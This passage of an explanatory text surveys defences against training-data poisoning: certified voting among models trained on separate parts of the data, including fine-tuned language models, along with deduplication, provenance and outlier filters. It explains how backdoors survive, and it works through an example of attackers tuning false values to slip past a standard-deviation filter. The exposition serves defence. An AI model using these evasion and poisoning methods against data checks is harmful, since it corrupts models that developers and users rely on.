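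A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. Adding or removing one example therefore can't move any other example to a different part, so it can affect only one model and one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the examples in each part and fix all the random choices in advance.

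Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 70 to 30 that a sign means "must stop". An attacker who inserts or removes 19 training examples can change at most 19 votes, which leaves a majority of at least 51 to 49. A twentieth change could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule might settle in the attacker's favour. Altering an example counts as removing one and inserting another, possibly in a different part, so each alteration can change two votes and the result is guaranteed against only nine altered examples.

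If c is the winning answer and n_c its number of votes, the general formula for the number of changes that an answer can survive is

⌊(n_c − n_r) / 2⌋

where n_r is the runner-up's number of votes, plus one if the runner-up would win a tie, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula doesn't require a clean dataset to start from. If the models voted 70 to 30 after training on poisoned data, and the attacker changed at most 19 examples, clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the attacker's influence.

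*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote also protects against backdoors. The models vote on the image containing the trigger, and the same margin applies. This doesn't help if the trigger also fools models trained on clean data, as some natural triggers do.

The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed answer.

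| Data | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among more models can in principle withstand more changes to the training data, up to half the number of models. But on the road signs, doubling the number of models from 50 to 100 lowered the vote's accuracy from 89.2% to 55.9% and also weakened the guarantee. With 100 parts, each model had about 390 photographs from which to learn 43 kinds of sign, or roughly nine of each. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks trained on all the data score above 90%, so the 50-model vote loses more than 20 percentage points of accuracy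 in exchange for protection against nine changes in 50,000 examples.

Splitting the data among models reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general visual features from the complete set of unlabelled images, and each needs only its own share of the labels. With this method, 400 models reached 95.8% accuracy on the road signs, and for half the test images the answer was correct and would stay correct if the attacker flipped 176 labels.

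### Getting more protection from the same data

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the models' training sets overlap. They split the data into smaller pieces, give each piece to several models, and train more models so that each still sees the same amount of data. A poisoned example reaches several models, but some of them may already vote for the attacker's answer, so the attacker gains nothing from corrupting those. Compared with using separate training sets, this raised the share of test images with a correct, guaranteed answer by up to 4.77 percentage points on road signs and 3.87 on CIFAR-10. It didn't lower ordinary accuracy, but it requires training several times as many models.

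There may be little room for a fundamentally better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, then no learner with N examples can tolerate many more than N/n poisoned ones. If 100 examples are enough and the developers have 10,000, they can train 100 models on 100 examples each and tolerate up to about 50 changes to the data, which is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and reaching the limit requires a learner that uses data as efficiently as possible.

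The formula for the vote also assumes the worst case, in which a single bad example is enough to change a model's answer. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips each model can withstand. If every vote in the 70-to-30 example takes at least five flips to change, overturning the result takes at least 100 flips instead of 20.

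With this calculation, splitting the training data into a few large parts can give stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. On CIFAR-10, ten models had a median guarantee of 219 flipped labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On handwritten digits, the figures were 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. A single model trained on all the data sometimes did even better. On the task of telling the digit 1 from 7, one model still had guaranteed correct answers for almost 80% of the images at a level of corruption where the best ensemble had none.

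These results cast doubt on whether the models' robustness comes from splitting the data. Splitting may mainly make robustness easier to prove. But the calculations cover only label flips and are exact only for infinitely wide networks, so for the networks that developers use, they don't yet replace voting.

Some data is hard to split. In a social network, the links between people help predict their labels, and every split cuts links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that when an attacker could change both labels and links, the network could in practice be split into only about ten parts, and there was hardly any useful guarantee against even one change.

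### Voting language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the idea to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each, and had the copies vote on which tool to use. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the winning tool. The winning tool was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

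Free text is harder to protect because one changed word can alter everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies of another small model on separate parts of a preference dataset. They could guarantee an average of about six tokens at the start of each answer against one changed example. Against nine changed examples, they could guarantee the first token for only 46% of prompts, which rose to 62% when they added a run-off vote between the leading candidates.

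The vote can still help when too much data is poisoned for the guarantee to hold. In one test, an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 copies. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote.

However, all the copies started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor from pretraining would be present in every copy. Pretraining each copy separately would fix this, but hardly any developer could afford it.

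The guarantee also doesn't cover natural errors at ordinary rates. If 5% of the 39,209 road-sign photographs had wrong labels, nearly 2,000 errors would be spread over the 50 parts, but the vote can withstand at most 25 changes. The models might well tolerate such errors if they were random, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Validation, duplicates and provenance

Developers of very large models can rarely train hundreds of copies of a model, so they rely mostly on checking and removing data before training. Validation compares incoming data with simple expectations, such as a plausible range for temperatures or the usual share of zeros in a column. It can catch a sensor that switches to Fahrenheit or a database join that fails. Problems are easier to find than to repair, since automatic cleaning tools did little to limit the harm from badly placed errors. An attacker who knows the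 validation rules can also write data that satisfies them.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Software finds exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by measuring how many short phrases two documents share. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model released in November 2025, removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that appeared in several documents. This thwarts an attacker who posts one poisoned page thousands of times, but an attacker who needs only 250 documents can word each one differently. Deduplication can even help the second attacker. If 1,000 websites carry the same accurate paragraph and ten carry differently worded versions of a false one, deduplication may leave one accurate copy and ten false ones.

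Provenance records show where data came from and who has changed it. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries published *AI Data Security*, guidance that recommends hashes, digital signatures and a record of each dataset's origin. Such records help investigators find the cause of corruption and let developers remove everything from a source that turns out to be unreliable. Developers can also use them to limit how much any one source contributes. If no account may supply more than 0.1% of the examples, an attacker who wants to control 5% needs at least 50 accounts.

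Developers could combine provenance with voting by assigning whole accounts, instead of single examples, to the parts of the training data. A 70 to 30 majority would then hold even if any 19 accounts were removed or added, however many examples each had supplied. The accounts would have to be hard to forge. The parts would also differ more from one another, which would probably make the individual models less accurate.

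### Two ways that filters fail

A filter scores each example by how suspicious it looks and removes those with the worst scores. Many filters give bad scores to examples that are unlike the rest or are hard for a model to fit. Rare but genuine examples often have the same properties.

Suppose 10,000 photographs include 100 with wrong labels and 400 correctly labelled photographs of rare signs. A filter removes 90% of the wrongly labelled photographs, 60% of the rare-sign photographs and 2% of the other 9,500.

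| Kind of photograph | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Rare sign, correct label | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Common sign, correct label | 9,500 | 190 | 9,310 |

The filter removes nearly all the errors, but 83% of the photographs it removes are correctly labelled, and the share of correctly labelled rare signs falls from 4% to 1.7%. In effect, the developers have replaced label noise with selection bias. They could compensate by giving each remaining rare photograph a weight of 2.5, but only if they knew how often the filter removes such photographs. To measure that, they would need experts to check a sample of the photographs it removed.

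Filters also fail because attackers adapt to them. Suppose engineers discard every bridge reading more than three standard deviations from the average. If 10% of the readings are false values of 25 m, the average rises to 7 m and the standard deviation to 6 m. The false readings are then 18 m above the average, just under three standard deviations, so the filter keeps them. Even greater false heights would also pass, because they would raise the standard deviation in proportion.

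A filter that measures distances from the median and sets its limit using the known spread of uncorrupted readings would defeat this trick. The attacker could then report 5.29 m, just inside the new limit of 30 cm, and raise the average by about 2.9 cm. The better filter reduces the error in the average from 2 m to about 2.9 cm, but it removes none of the new false readings.

Defences of this kind work against known attacks but fail against attackers who adapt, according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who cite work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang as part of the evidence. A filter's success against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop someone who has studied it. Filters that look for harmful content have a similar weakness, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

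| Defence | Corruption it assumes | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | Label flips at known rates that depend only on the true label | The corrected loss averages to the clean loss | Flips aimed at particular inputs, wrong estimates of the rates, corrupt inputs |
| Importance weighting | A changed mixture of inputs, with every kind present in training | The weighted loss averages to the loss in use | New kinds of input, selection that depends on the label, poison among heavily weighted examples |
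| Trimming and robust estimation | At most a known share of corrupt examples, among genuine data of limited spread | A limit on the error of an average or on a model's average loss | More corruption than the limit allows, rare genuine groups that look like outliers |
| Voting among models trained on separate data | A limited number of inserted or removed examples | The answer to a given input stays the same | Errors spread over many parts, corruption in anything the models share |
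| Filtering and deduplication | Corrupt examples that look unusual or repeat one another | Usually none | Attackers who imitate genuine data, genuine examples that look unusual |
| Hashes and signatures | Changes to a file after someone has recorded or signed it | The check reveals any later change | Data that was false from the start, a saboteur with a valid account |
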